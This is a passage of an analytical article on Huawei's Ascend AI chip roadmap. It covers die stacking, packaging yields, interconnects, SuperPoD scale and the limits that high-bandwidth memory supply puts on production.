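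Ascend chips are easier to fold than phone chips in one respect. They contain many copies of the same core, so engineers can fold one core carefully and repeat it. The network, clock and power supply that connect the copies across a large die will be harder.

### Why He wants to fold the package too

Shorter wires inside a die do not bring in more data from outside. In a conventional AI package, the memory stacks and network connections line the sides of the logic die. He argues that this arrangement will eventually stop working because the computing area of a square die with sides of length N grows in proportion to N², while its edge grows only in proportion to N. A die with 20 mm sides has 400 mm² of area and 80 mm of edge. Doubling the sides would give four times the area but only twice the edge, so each arithmetic unit would receive half as much data.

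Folding the logic makes this worse, as Epoch AI also notes. Two layers with 20 mm sides hold twice as many arithmetic units as one, while the total edge length is still 80 mm. This hardly matters for work that needs a lot of arithmetic per byte, such as processing a prompt. But when a model generates its answer, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so folding an Ascend with the old connections would add little speed.

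He's solution is 3D Folding, which moves the connections from the edge of the die to its surfaces:

- Memory goes directly above or below the logic, joined by hybrid bonds.
- Power enters through the back of the die, with voltage regulators built into the package.
- Optical engines close to the package replace long copper cables for traffic between chips.

The number of connections on a surface grows with N², as computing does. A 400 mm² face has room for about 178 million bonds at the Kirin's spacing. If only one in a thousand carried data, at one gigabit per second each, those bonds would deliver a total of 22 terabytes per second, over five times the memory bandwidth of the 950DT.

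The geometric argument is sound, but the limit is less strict than He suggests. Newer memory sends more data across each millimetre of edge, and a package with several small dies has more total edge than one with a single large die. Huawei's roadmap relies on such improvements. From the 950DT to the 970, FP8 speed rises fourfold and memory bandwidth rises 3.6-fold, from 4 to 14.4 terabytes per second, before folding is introduced. The argument is also weaker for power, because large chips usually receive their current through bumps spread over the whole underside.

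A stack has only two outer faces, and memory, power and cooling all need space on them. DRAM bonded to a hot logic die is a particular problem because it loses its stored charge faster as it warms and has to be refreshed more often. The optical engines stay outside the stack, at the end of an electrical link about 5 cm long, so their traffic still has to leave the die and cross the package.

He Tingbo expects 3D Folding to provide most of the progress in AI hardware from about 2030 to 2035. She projects that "hardware integration", which she does not define, will grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2035. A hundredfold gain in nine years is about 1.67 times a year, far below the tenfold yearly improvement she gives as the upper end for AI.

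### Which bonding tools China can buy

Huawei chose this route partly because of export controls. According to Epoch AI, whose findings the table summarises, the controls that restrict lithography don't cover most of the machines that join wafers.

| Step | Main suppliers | Export controls on this type of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical channels | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Partial: Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
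| Filling the channels with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

"No" means that the rules do not specifically restrict that type of tool. SMIC and Huawei are on the US Entity List, so an American supplier may still need a licence to sell to them. Chinese buyers have more freedom to buy bonding machines because the main makers are European.

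Epoch AI concludes that the controls still allow two-layer stacking but become a problem when Huawei tries to raise yield or add a third layer. The third-layer claim is convincing, because every middle layer needs vertical channels through it, and the tools for making those channels are the most restricted. The yield claim is harder to follow, because the inspection tools that help a factory find defects are not controlled. China's own strength in etching and deposition should also reduce the effect of the restrictions on making vertical channels, and the Kirin 9050 Pro already has about 80,000 such channels.

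Chinese firms appear to be buying bonding machines. China's share of revenue at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of machines that bond single dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei would need such machines to stack large dies that had already been tested individually, but Besi's figures do not identify the customers or the products. EV Group, whose machines bond whole wafers as the Kirin requires, publishes no accounts. The Chinese equipment maker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, and the memory manufacturer YMTC has long used hybrid bonding for flash storage. Memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects, so YMTC's experience helps more with bonding than with designing an Ascend chip.

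### Nvidia plans to stack logic first

Nvidia will probably reach stacked logic two years before Ascend. Its Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies made on TSMC's A16 process. Epoch AI estimates that two A16 layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times the 137 million of a flat Ascend on SMIC's N+4. But designers often use an older process for the lower layer. AMD's MI450X, for example, puts a 2 nm-class die on a 3 nm-class base. With N3P underneath, Feynman would have about 475 million, still around three and a half times the flat Ascend's density.

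Folding will not close the density gap with Nvidia when it reaches Ascend. Huawei plans 292 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2030 Kirin, but its formula gives higher figures than the industry's usual one. By the usual formula, the density is about 215 million, slightly below the 224 million that TSMC's N3P achieves in a single layer. An Ascend 990 as dense as that Kirin would therefore roughly match the single-layer silicon in Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation. Huawei's 2031 target of 400 million converts to about 295 million, well short of the estimate for Nvidia's 2028 generation, Feynman.

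## What will make the 2027 to 2029 Ascend chips faster?

Until folding arrives, Huawei has to make Ascend chips faster with flat silicon that hardly gets denser. A chip's peak speed is the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each unit performs per clock cycle, times the clock speed. Huawei can add silicon, devote more of it to arithmetic, raise the clock speed, or use numbers with fewer bits so that the same circuits perform more operations per cycle. Faster memory does not raise the peak speed, but it lets the chip run near that speed more of the time.

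Huawei plans to quadruple peak speed between the 950 and the 970. Epoch AI assigns the 950 and 960 to SMIC's N+3 process and thinks the 970 will probably move to N+4, which should be about 20% denser. That would account for a factor of 1.2, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 would have to come from other changes. Epoch AI, which calls the plan "largely a packaging roadmap", expects larger dies, more dies per package, or both.

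This is an inference, because the 2025 and 2026 keynotes give speeds, memory and network bandwidth but no process, die size, clock speed or power for the 960 or 970. Tingbo He's May paper supports it in general terms, since it lists chiplets, meaning several smaller dies in one package, among the techniques that Ascend will rely on until about 2030.

### More silicon in each package

If the 960DT gets its doubled speed entirely from extra silicon, it needs about 1,600 mm² of logic, up from 800 mm² in the 950. Huawei could use two 800 mm² dies or four 400 mm² dies. At the defect density assumed earlier, a wafer yields enough good dies for 4 packages with the large dies or 12 with the small ones, so using four small dies is much better.

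The memory figures also suggest that the 960DT is two 950DTs in one package. Epoch AI describes a 96 GB version of the 950DT with four memory sites, each holding a 24 GB stack. The 144 GB version would need 36 GB stacks on the same four sites, and the 960DT's 288 GB would need eight such stacks. Two 950DTs would therefore match the 960DT's computing speed and memory capacity, although each stack would have to deliver 1.2 terabytes per second instead of 1. Huawei reportedly combined two 910Bs in this way to make the 910C. Reusing a finished die would help explain why the 960DT is early, but Huawei has not described the package.

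Several dies do not work quite like one large die, because data moves more slowly between dies than from a die's own memory. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Ascend systems, reports that the link between the 910C's two dies carries up to 540 gigabytes per second, while each die reads its own memory at 1,600 gigabytes per second. A die therefore reads its neighbour's memory at about a third of that speed at best. For each die in a four-die package, three quarters of the memory would be attached to other dies, so software would have to place data carefully unless Huawei builds much faster links.

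Each added part also makes assembly more likely to fail. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of earlier Ascend packages worked. A 910C has ten main parts (two logic dies and eight 16 GB memory stacks), so an 80% yield implies that each part is attached successfully about 97.8% of the time. The table applies this rate to possible designs for the newer chips and assumes 50 good logic dies per wafer for all of them. The 970 needs about seven dies after accounting for the gain from N+4.

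| Chip | Assumed contents | Packages per wafer before assembly losses | Packaging yield | FP8 PFLOPS per wafer after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 2 logic dies, 4 memory stacks | 25 | 87% | 22 |
| 960DT | 4 logic dies, 8 memory stacks | 12.5 | 77% | 19 |
| 970 | 7 logic dies, 8 memory stacks | 7.1 | 72% | 20 |

In this example, the chips become four times as fast, but the computing power from each wafer falls slightly. Assembly losses cancel the benefit of the denser process, even with the table's optimistic assumption that N+4 starts out with no more defects than N+3. A failed 960DT would also waste four good logic dies and eight memory stacks.

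Seven logic dies and eight stacks of roughly 120 mm² each would cover about 3,800 mm², or 4.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC's packages reach 5.5 times that area in 2026 and should reach 14 times in 2028, according to Epoch AI. Known methods can therefore produce a package for the 970, but Huawei's Chinese suppliers have to make it in volume without TSMC.

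Doubling the silicon at the same voltage and clock speed doubles the power. If a 950DT uses 600 watts, a 960DT of this design would use about 1,200. The 970 would use about 2,000 even if N+4 reduced the energy per operation by 15%. Lowering the voltage would save energy but require even more silicon.

### More work from the same silicon

A die also contains circuits that move data, control the memory and communicate with other chips. If arithmetic circuits take up 40% of a die and Huawei moves enough of the other circuits off it to raise that share to 50%, peak speed rises by a quarter without a larger die. Nvidia does this in Rubin by putting the input and output circuits on separate dies, which can use an older and cheaper process.

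Huawei may have already achieved much of this gain, since the purported photograph of the 950PR seems to show separate input and output dies beside the logic. Nvidia is going further by moving some memory control into the bottom layer of the HBM stack, which it says frees 25% more area for computing. Huawei mentions nothing similar in its roadmap.

Huawei also added hardware for SIMT to the 950, which made the chip easier to program but took up some of its area. SIMT is a way of running many small threads at once, and Nvidia's software relies on it. The 960 can reuse these circuits, but they will take up space on every new die.

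Raising the clock takes no extra wafer area, but it uses a lot of power. If a 20% higher clock needs 10% more voltage, power rises by 45% (1.2 × 1.1²). Fewer dies will also pass the speed test. Higher clocks may make the 960 and 970 somewhat faster, but they cannot plausibly double performance.

Nearly all of the 950's improvement over the 910C in speed per square millimetre comes from the switch to FP8, a shorter number format. Xu gave 300 PFLOPS for 384 Ascend 910Cs, or 0.78 PFLOPS per chip, presumably at 16-bit precision, since the 910C does not support FP8. With 1,330 mm² of logic per chip, that is 0.59 TFLOPS (trillion calculations per second) per square millimetre. The 950 reaches 1.25 in FP8. If its 16-bit speed is half of that, as is usual, it reaches about 0.63, only 7% more than the 910C.

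Huawei can't repeat that gain on the way to the 970, because the roadmap doubles the FP8 and FP4 speeds separately in each generation. The 960PR, which is to be twice as fast as the 960DT in FP4, may be an exception. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. FP4 has two and the common FP8 format has four, so about four FP4 multipliers fit in the space of one FP8 multiplier. The wires and storage that feed each multiplier shrink only by half. Huawei may have designed the 960PR around 4-bit arithmetic or put twice as much silicon in the package.

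Low precision uses no extra wafers and saves memory. The weights of a model with 10 trillion parameters take up 10 terabytes in FP8 and 5 in FP4. However, rounding numbers to four bits can make a model less accurate. Xu says Huawei's own 4-bit format, HiF4, which the 960 will support, is more precise than other FP4 formats. The chip's FP4 speed does not help with any work that still needs eight bits.

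### What faster memory adds

Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text. At 4 terabytes per second, a 950DT takes 25 milliseconds to read 100 GB of weights. A 960DT takes about 10 milliseconds and a 970 about 7. When bandwidth is the limit, the 960DT is up to 2.4 times as fast as the 950DT, a larger gain than its increase in computing speed suggests. The 970 adds only another factor of 1.5.

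If the 970 has eight memory stacks, each would need to deliver 1.8 terabytes per second. HBM3E delivers about 1.2 and the newer HBM4 about 2, which is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that Huawei expects its suppliers to reach a level between the two by the end of 2028. Increasing bandwidth therefore requires no extra logic wafers, but it depends on memory that Chinese manufacturers do not yet produce.

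### UnifiedBus: one protocol between chips

A large model runs on thousands of chips, which have to exchange data constantly. He writes that moving data uses over 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster. In a conventional cluster, chips use one protocol to reach their host processor, another within the server and a third between servers. At each boundary, a device has to store the data, convert it and confirm its arrival before sending it on.

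UnifiedBus replaces these protocols with one and gives all the memory in a SuperPoD a common set of addresses. To read another chip's memory, a chip issues a read instruction, much as it would for its own. The hardware uses the address to locate the data and fetches it, without software having to prepare a message at either end. UnifiedBus combines more than ten protocols, according to a Huawei press release carried in *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters* (Baldock, 2026).

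According to Huawei's press release, UnifiedBus cuts the round-trip delay from 7 microseconds to 2. But Xu said in 2025 that the best existing technology already achieved about 3 microseconds between cabinets. If both figures measure the same thing, UnifiedBus cuts the delay by about a third compared with the best alternative, rather than by more than two thirds.

The 100 nanoseconds in He's paper can only apply to short distances. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to cross a metre of glass fibre, so a round trip over 100 metres takes a microsecond before any switch handles the data.

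The shared addresses also let an Ascend use ordinary DDR memory elsewhere in the system. Huawei says this reduces the HBM each chip needs when training a 10-trillion-parameter model. That is plausible for data the chip seldom uses, such as stored intermediate results, but DDR accessed over a network cannot match the 9.6 terabytes per second of the memory next to the logic.

Connections that share a single protocol can still differ in speed. Epoch AI notes that Huawei still uses different links and switches at different distances, and that its current systems keep separate networks for some traffic. In the 384-chip system, according to *StrataCL*, one level of switches connects the eight chips in each server and another connects the servers.

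Huawei wants software to follow this hierarchy. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026) sets out an architecture with layers running from the core through the package, board and rack to the data centre. It builds on bulk synchronous parallel computing, in which processors calculate separately, exchange results and wait for one another before the next step. The architecture nests this process by repeating it within each layer. For example, 64 chips in a rack can add up their results so that the rack sends out one total instead of 64 values.

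### Hi-ONE: a shorter electrical path

Signals in copper weaken with distance, especially at higher data rates. He considers copper reliable at 400 gigabits per second per chip but impractical at several terabits, because the cables become too short and too bulky. Optical fibre carries signals much further, but in the conventional arrangement the signal first travels through about 100 cm of copper before an optical module turns it into light.

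Hi-ONE moves that conversion next to the chip:

1. The Ascend sends an electrical signal over about 5 cm of wiring to the optical engine.
2. An analogue circuit corrects and amplifies the signal, which then modulates light from a built-in source.
3. A fibre carries the light up to 100 metres.
4. A receiver at the other end turns it back into an electrical signal.

Many optical modules contain a digital processor that cleans up the signal. Hi-ONE does not use a heavy processor for this, which makes the engine simpler and reduces its power use. Huawei designed UnifiedBus to tolerate the additional bit errors.

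LogicFolding and Hi-ONE both shorten the electrical path, but for different reasons. LogicFolding shortens the wires on a die, which lets the circuit run faster. Hi-ONE mainly reduces power use and increases bandwidth. It removes 95 cm of copper, but that saves only about 5 nanoseconds of a 2-microsecond round trip, and the light still has to travel to the other cabinet.

Huawei chose near-packaged optics, which keep the optical engine outside the chip package, over co-packaged optics, which put the engine and the chip on one substrate. 王 (2026) explains in *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布 昇腾960超节点将采用NPO光引擎* that co-packaging performs best but usually makes it impossible to replace a broken engine by itself. Keeping the engine separate also prevents an optical fault from ruining a package of logic and memory, which are scarce for Huawei.

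According to Huawei's text in Caijing, 5,500 Hi-ONE units do the work of 48,000 optical modules in the new SuperPoD. The numbers are consistent. At 7.2 terabits per second each, the engines carry 39,600 terabits per second in total, and the modules would carry 38,400 at 0.8 each. (He's paper gave 8 terabits per engine, so the product is slightly slower than the May figure.)

Huawei puts the power saving at more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips. That is roughly a tenth of the 1,200 watts in the example above. Fewer parts should also mean fewer breakdowns. If 1% of the modules failed each year, technicians would replace 480, compared with 55 Hi-ONE engines at the same failure rate. Huawei says the system runs twice as long without a fault and is available 99.8% of the time, which leaves about 17 hours of downtime a year.

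### A smaller SuperPoD than planned

newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026) carries Huawei's English release, which calls the system the Atlas 960E. It joins up to 4,096 Ascend 960s and reaches 8 EFLOPS in FP8 or 16 in FP4, where one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. In 2025 Xu had announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips, 30 EFLOPS in FP8 and 220 cabinets. The new system has about a quarter of the chips and computing power.

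The Atlas 950 has shrunk too. Xu planned it with 8,192 chips, but *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026) reports a maximum of 1,024 for that generation. The 8,192-chip version was also supposed to reach 8 EFLOPS in FP8, at the end of 2026. The 960E will therefore provide that performance in 2027, a year later than Xu had planned to reach it, but with half as many chips.

Huawei did not explain the reduction in its announcement. The "E" could stand for a smaller version, with a larger one still to come, but 李 gives 4,096 as the maximum for the Ascend 960 SuperPoD. The older system's design suggests a technical reason. Epoch AI describes it as eight blocks of 1,024 chips joined by another layer of switches, which a 1,024-chip system can do without. Smaller systems are also easier to assemble and keep running, and Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with racks of 72 chips.

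The release date is still unclear. 李 and 王 both list the liquid-cooled version for the third quarter of 2027, while another report lists it for the fourth. The 960E is fully liquid-cooled, so the air-cooled version's earlier date probably does not apply to it. Huawei wrote in its headline that it "launches" the system, but in a statement the same day, published in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), it described the system as "currently under testing".

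Huawei's statements about the Ascend 950 SuperPoDs conflict in a similar way. Wang said in the keynote that they were already in commercial use. According to a question-and-answer summary that LiveNews.co.nz also published, Xu told journalists the same day that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still being tested and that large-scale supply would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The systems already in commercial use therefore probably contain the 950PR.

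### How much of the peak speed will customers get?

Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a system's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Huawei says MFU can fall to 20% in a conventional cluster of 100,000 chips because processors sit idle while data moves between them. 李 reports that Huawei's computing chief, Yang Chaobin, said UnifiedBus raises MFU to 35%. The same chips would then do 75% more useful work.

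In its keynote text, Huawei claims a larger gain, with MFU improving 2.75 times when a 100,000-chip cluster consists of SuperPoDs with about 4,000 chips instead of servers with eight. This figure comes from a simulation by Huawei's Markov laboratory. The same improvement from 20% would give an MFU of 55%, so the simulation must use a different baseline from Yang's or different assumptions. 李 does not say whether the 35% is a measurement, but it cannot come from a cluster of finished 960 SuperPoDs, because none are on sale yet.

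These gains can be roughly checked against Huawei's keynote text, which puts communication at more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. If the share were exactly 40%, removing all communication would make training 1.67 times as fast (1/0.6). To come from reduced communication alone, Yang's gain of 1.75 times would require a share of at least 43%, and the simulated gain of 2.75 times would require at least 64%. Both shares are consistent with "more than 40%", but the simulated gain would require either a very inefficient comparison system or savings beyond communication.

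Epoch AI doubts that the advertised link speeds are a good measure of such gains. Huawei lists the 950's interconnect bandwidth as 2 terabytes per second. This probably counts both directions, which would let each chip send 1 terabyte per second into the network. But data may reach distant chips more slowly. If 1,000 chips send data to another part of the system at once, and the links to that part carry only 250 terabytes per second, each chip gets a quarter of its full sending rate.

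Bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass between two halves of the system at once, would settle this, but Epoch AI finds that Huawei does not publish it. Nvidia's 72-chip racks let every chip send at its full 0.9 terabytes per second, although the rate drops to 0.1 outside the rack. Huawei's 384-chip system also gives every chip its full rate, about 0.4 terabytes per second, but Epoch AI argues that Huawei cannot do this for thousands of chips.

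The distance between chips in the network affects how fast they can communicate. Küstür (2026), in *Huawei UnifiedBus ile milyon NPU’luk yapay zeka kümesi kuruyor*, lists an optical switching device with 176 ports of 1.6 terabits per second. With one chip per port, it connects directly to only 176 chips, so a message across a 4,096-chip system may have to pass through several devices and share their links with other traffic. Beyond 4,096 chips, data has to leave the SuperPoD. 凤凰网's *华为副董事长汪涛：发布全球首个NPO技术超节点昇腾960* (2026) reports that further UnifiedBus or Ethernet-based links can join SuperPoDs into clusters of up to a million chips. The parts of such a cluster, which Huawei describes as one computer, will not all communicate equally fast.

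How much narrow links slow a system depends on the work. Some models consist of many "experts", parts that each handle only some of the input, and a large SuperPoD can spread these over many chips. According to Huawei figures that Epoch AI cites, 96% of the messages in this arrangement are only two bytes long. Sending two bytes takes almost no time on any modern link, so low latency matters more than high bandwidth, which suits UnifiedBus. Narrow links would do more to slow training that moves large blocks of data across the whole system.

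Results from real training runs are still scarce. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run of its R2 model on earlier Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Xu calls the results of training tests on the 950DT "pretty good" but gives no figures.

### More chips need more wafers and memory

If MFU really rose from 20% to 35%, a customer could do the same training with 43% fewer chips, which would save silicon. Adding chips to make up for their low speed uses more silicon. Huawei is deploying an Atlas 950 cluster with 256,000 cards. With one two-die chip per card and 50 good dies per wafer, that cluster needs more than 10,000 wafers before packaging losses.

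The 960DT changes this only slightly. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s, the chips that Epoch AI compares with the 950, has a peak of 972 PFLOPS in FP4. Huawei would need 243 of its 960DTs to match it. With four logic dies each and the packaging yield assumed above, they would take about 25 wafers. They would also need 70 terabytes of HBM, which is already in short supply, more than three times as much as the Nvidia rack.

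## How does memory supply limit Ascend production?

Huawei can't use a logic die for training until it has memory to package with it. The 950DT needs four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the 960DT probably needs eight. Epoch AI considers the supply of these stacks, rather than of SMIC's wafers, the tightest limit on Ascend production in 2026. Huawei's stock of Korean HBM from before the December 2024 export controls is running out, and Chinese manufacturers are still learning to make HBM.

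### From memory wafer to tested stack

HBM stores bits as ordinary DRAM does, as charges in billions of tiny capacitors. What makes it harder to produce is that the dies have to work as a stack:

1. The factory builds the memory circuits on a wafer, then adds TSVs by etching deep holes into the silicon and filling them with copper.
2. It tests every die and records which ones work.
3. It glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds the back until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick and the copper channels reach the surface.
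4. It saws the wafer into dies, which crack easily at this thickness, and discards the bad ones.
5. It places eight or twelve good dies on a base die, which passes data to and from the processor, and joins each layer to the next, usually with tiny solder bumps.
6. It tests the finished stack before a packaging firm mounts it beside the logic.

Each layer added to a memory stack can fail. If each succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ. *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, puts the yield of CXMT's stacking stage at about 70%. CXMT builds eight-layer stacks, so this implies a p of about 95.6%. At the same p, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work, and a failure in the top layer wastes the eleven good dies below it.

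CXMT loses even more dies before stacking. HardverFokusz.hu puts the wafer-stage yield at 30%, so of every 100 memory dies, 30 pass the test and 21 end up in a working stack. If CXMT stacked its dies without testing them, only about one eight-layer stack in 15,000 would work (0.3⁸). No test catches every faulty die, however. If 1% of the dies that pass are faulty, they spoil 8% of eight-layer stacks and 11% of twelve-layer ones, unless spare circuits can replace the faulty part.

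The 30/70 split comes from a single secondary source, but the total is better supported. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30%, compared with around 70% for SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. At those yields, SK Hynix gets roughly two to three and a half times as many working stacks from the same number of dies.

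### Four sources of memory in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Ascend production by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The table gives its median figures for 2026.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT (96 GB) | 240,000 |
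| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT (96 GB) | 80,000 |

Half of these chips contain no HBM. Of the other half, fewer than a third use HBM made in China.

### The foreign stockpile

The stockpile estimate starts with the 13 million 16 GB stacks of HBM that Chinese companies gathered in the last months of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had produced about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, using 6.1 million stacks in total. If one in five packages failed and its memory was lost, Huawei used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work. The estimate also includes 150,000 chips made with smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough stockpiled memory to make that many more in 2026. This brings the 910C total for 2026 to 430,000.

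Each million stacks added to or subtracted from the original stockpile changes this result by 80,000 chips. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* mentions a report of 7 million Samsung HBM chips bought in the month before the controls. That figure covers one supplier and one month, so it does not contradict the 13 million. But if the 7 million were the whole stockpile, Huawei's share would have run out during 2025.

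Huawei also can't use the remaining stacks in its newer chips. Most are HBM2E, two generations older than the HBM3E in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Eight of them give a 910C about 3.2 terabytes per second, or 0.4 each, while a 950DT needs 1 terabyte per second from each of its four stacks. The leftover memory can therefore only go into more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects it to run out by the end of 2026.

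### Why the 950 comes with two kinds of memory

At the start of 2026, CXMT produced plenty of the slower LPDDR memory but very little HBM. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei designed one version of the 950 that didn't need HBM and reserved the scarce HBM stacks for the other. The schedule fits this explanation, because the 950PR went into volume production early in the year and the 950DT had to wait until CXMT could expand.

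The 950PR can manage with less bandwidth because, on long prompts, arithmetic takes it longer than reading the model's weights from memory. At its announced speeds, it performs 625 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (1 PFLOPS divided by 1.6 terabytes per second). An FP8 weight occupies one byte, and the chip uses it for two operations per token (a word or part of a word). Arithmetic therefore becomes the slower step once the chip processes more than about 310 tokens together. Prompts often run to thousands of tokens, so faster memory would add little.

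With a model that has 100 GB of weights, the 950PR could generate at most 16 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 40 for the 950DT. Serving many users at once produces more tokens each time the chip reads the weights, but the chip must then also read the stored context of every conversation.

In 2025, Xu justified the split by cost, not scarcity. The 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, was to be cheaper than HBM3E and so reduce what customers spend on hardware for processing prompts and making recommendations. Xu also argued that these tasks need less memory on the chip if the system can keep some data elsewhere. This explanation is also reasonable, since Nvidia gets more HBM than any other company and still sells the RTX Pro 6000, which has about the same FP4 speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR. Huawei might have made a chip like the 950PR even with plenty of HBM, but probably would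 not have made it half of the year's production.

It is still unclear who manufactures HiBL 1.0 or the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0. Huawei calls both memories its own, but that may mean only that it designed them. The Straits Times noted in September that Huawei had given few production details, and Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, still found no named supplier in late November. CXMT is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI suggests that CXMT may have developed a custom memory for the 950PR, since a part with one supplier and one customer need not follow an industry standard. XMC is another possibility for HBM, because the South China Morning Post linked it to a Huawei HBM project in July 2024. If either firm makes them, HiBL and HiZQ would not add to China's memory supply, because they would use wafers that could otherwise go to the firm's other products.

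Epoch AI concludes that the 96 GB version of Huawei's 950DT has four memory stacks of eight layers each, instead of twelve. Huawei lists it with the same bandwidth as the 144 GB version, whereas a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and only 3 terabytes per second. Eight-layer stacks are easier to make, and CXMT is more likely to produce them in quantity.

### How much HBM can CXMT and XMC make?

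The figures for CXMT originate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report based partly on CXMT's filings for its stock market listing. The table combines the report's estimates of monthly wafer capacity with the share of CXMT's HBM that Epoch AI assigns to Huawei.

| End of year | CXMT wafers per month, all memory | CXMT wafers per month, HBM | HBM as a share of capacity | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM that year |
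|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

Epoch AI adds output from XMC equal to a tenth of CXMT's and assumes all of it goes to Huawei. It also adjusts for timing, because CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026 and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend. These two delays cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month would give.

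The inputs allow a rough check of the estimate of 240,000 950DTs. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month is 360,000 wafers, and a quarter of that is 90,000. Huawei would get 67,500 of these and another 9,000 from XMC, for a total of 76,500. The 240,000 950DTs contain 23 million GB, so each wafer supplies about 300 GB, or 100 dies of 3 GB. Roughly 500 such dies fit on a wafer if each measures about 120 mm². About one die in five reaches a working Ascend, which is close to what the reported yields would give after packaging losses, so the estimate already allows for CXMT's poor yields.

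The timing is more doubtful. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, in which a manufacturer runs wafers before fully qualifying the process, and expects mass production in 2027. According to Reuters, CXMT planned at the end of October to begin limited production within two months. Any HBM3E from that production is too late for an Ascend finished in 2026.

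The older HBM3 could have been available sooner. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October 2025 that CXMT had delivered samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* puts the start of production at the end of that year. But on 25 November 2026, Downing wrote that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume yet. The 240,000 950DTs would need 960,000 working stacks, which would count as volume. Either CXMT and XMC supplied Huawei with more than outsiders noticed, or many of these chips will slip into 2027. The second explanation fits better with Xu's statement in September that large-scale supply of the 950DT would begin around the turn of the year.

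CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary memory now earns higher margins than HBM and gave CXMT an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. If, for example, 80% of the memory on an ordinary wafer is saleable but only 20% of that on an HBM wafer, HBM has to sell for four times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue, before the cost of stacking. The forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month by 2028 therefore allows for government pressure. If Beijing pushes less hard, or ordinary memory stays this profitable, CXMT may convert fewer wafers.

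Other Chinese chip designers want the same stacks. Reuters reports that CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several of them, and Epoch AI names Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba as competitors for domestic HBM. If Huawei got half of CXMT's HBM in 2026 instead of three quarters, the number of chips would fall from 240,000 to about 170,000.

Rising prices also point to a shortage. In September, Reuters reported sharp increases at Huawei, Cambricon and others (*China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, 2026), and later put them at 20 to 50%. The Straits Times reported a 60% increase for the 950DT and said Huawei had told customers that tight component supply was to blame.

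### How much do smugglers add?

Nobody outside the trade knows how much HBM is smuggled into China. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the published monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in the smuggling. It treats revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, assumes a price of $15 per GB, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. This gives Huawei enough smuggled HBM for 80,000 950DTs in 2026, but the distributors may have earned the extra revenue in other ways, and Epoch AI calls the figure highly speculative.

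The price assumption is also out of date. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites an investigation by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker says that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 GB, the old price was near the assumed $15 per GB, but the new one is $110 to $170. At $110, the revenue that Epoch AI converts into 80,000 chips would buy enough memory for only about 11,000. That figure is probably too low, because the broker's price includes every intermediary's margin and because prices were lower for part of the year.

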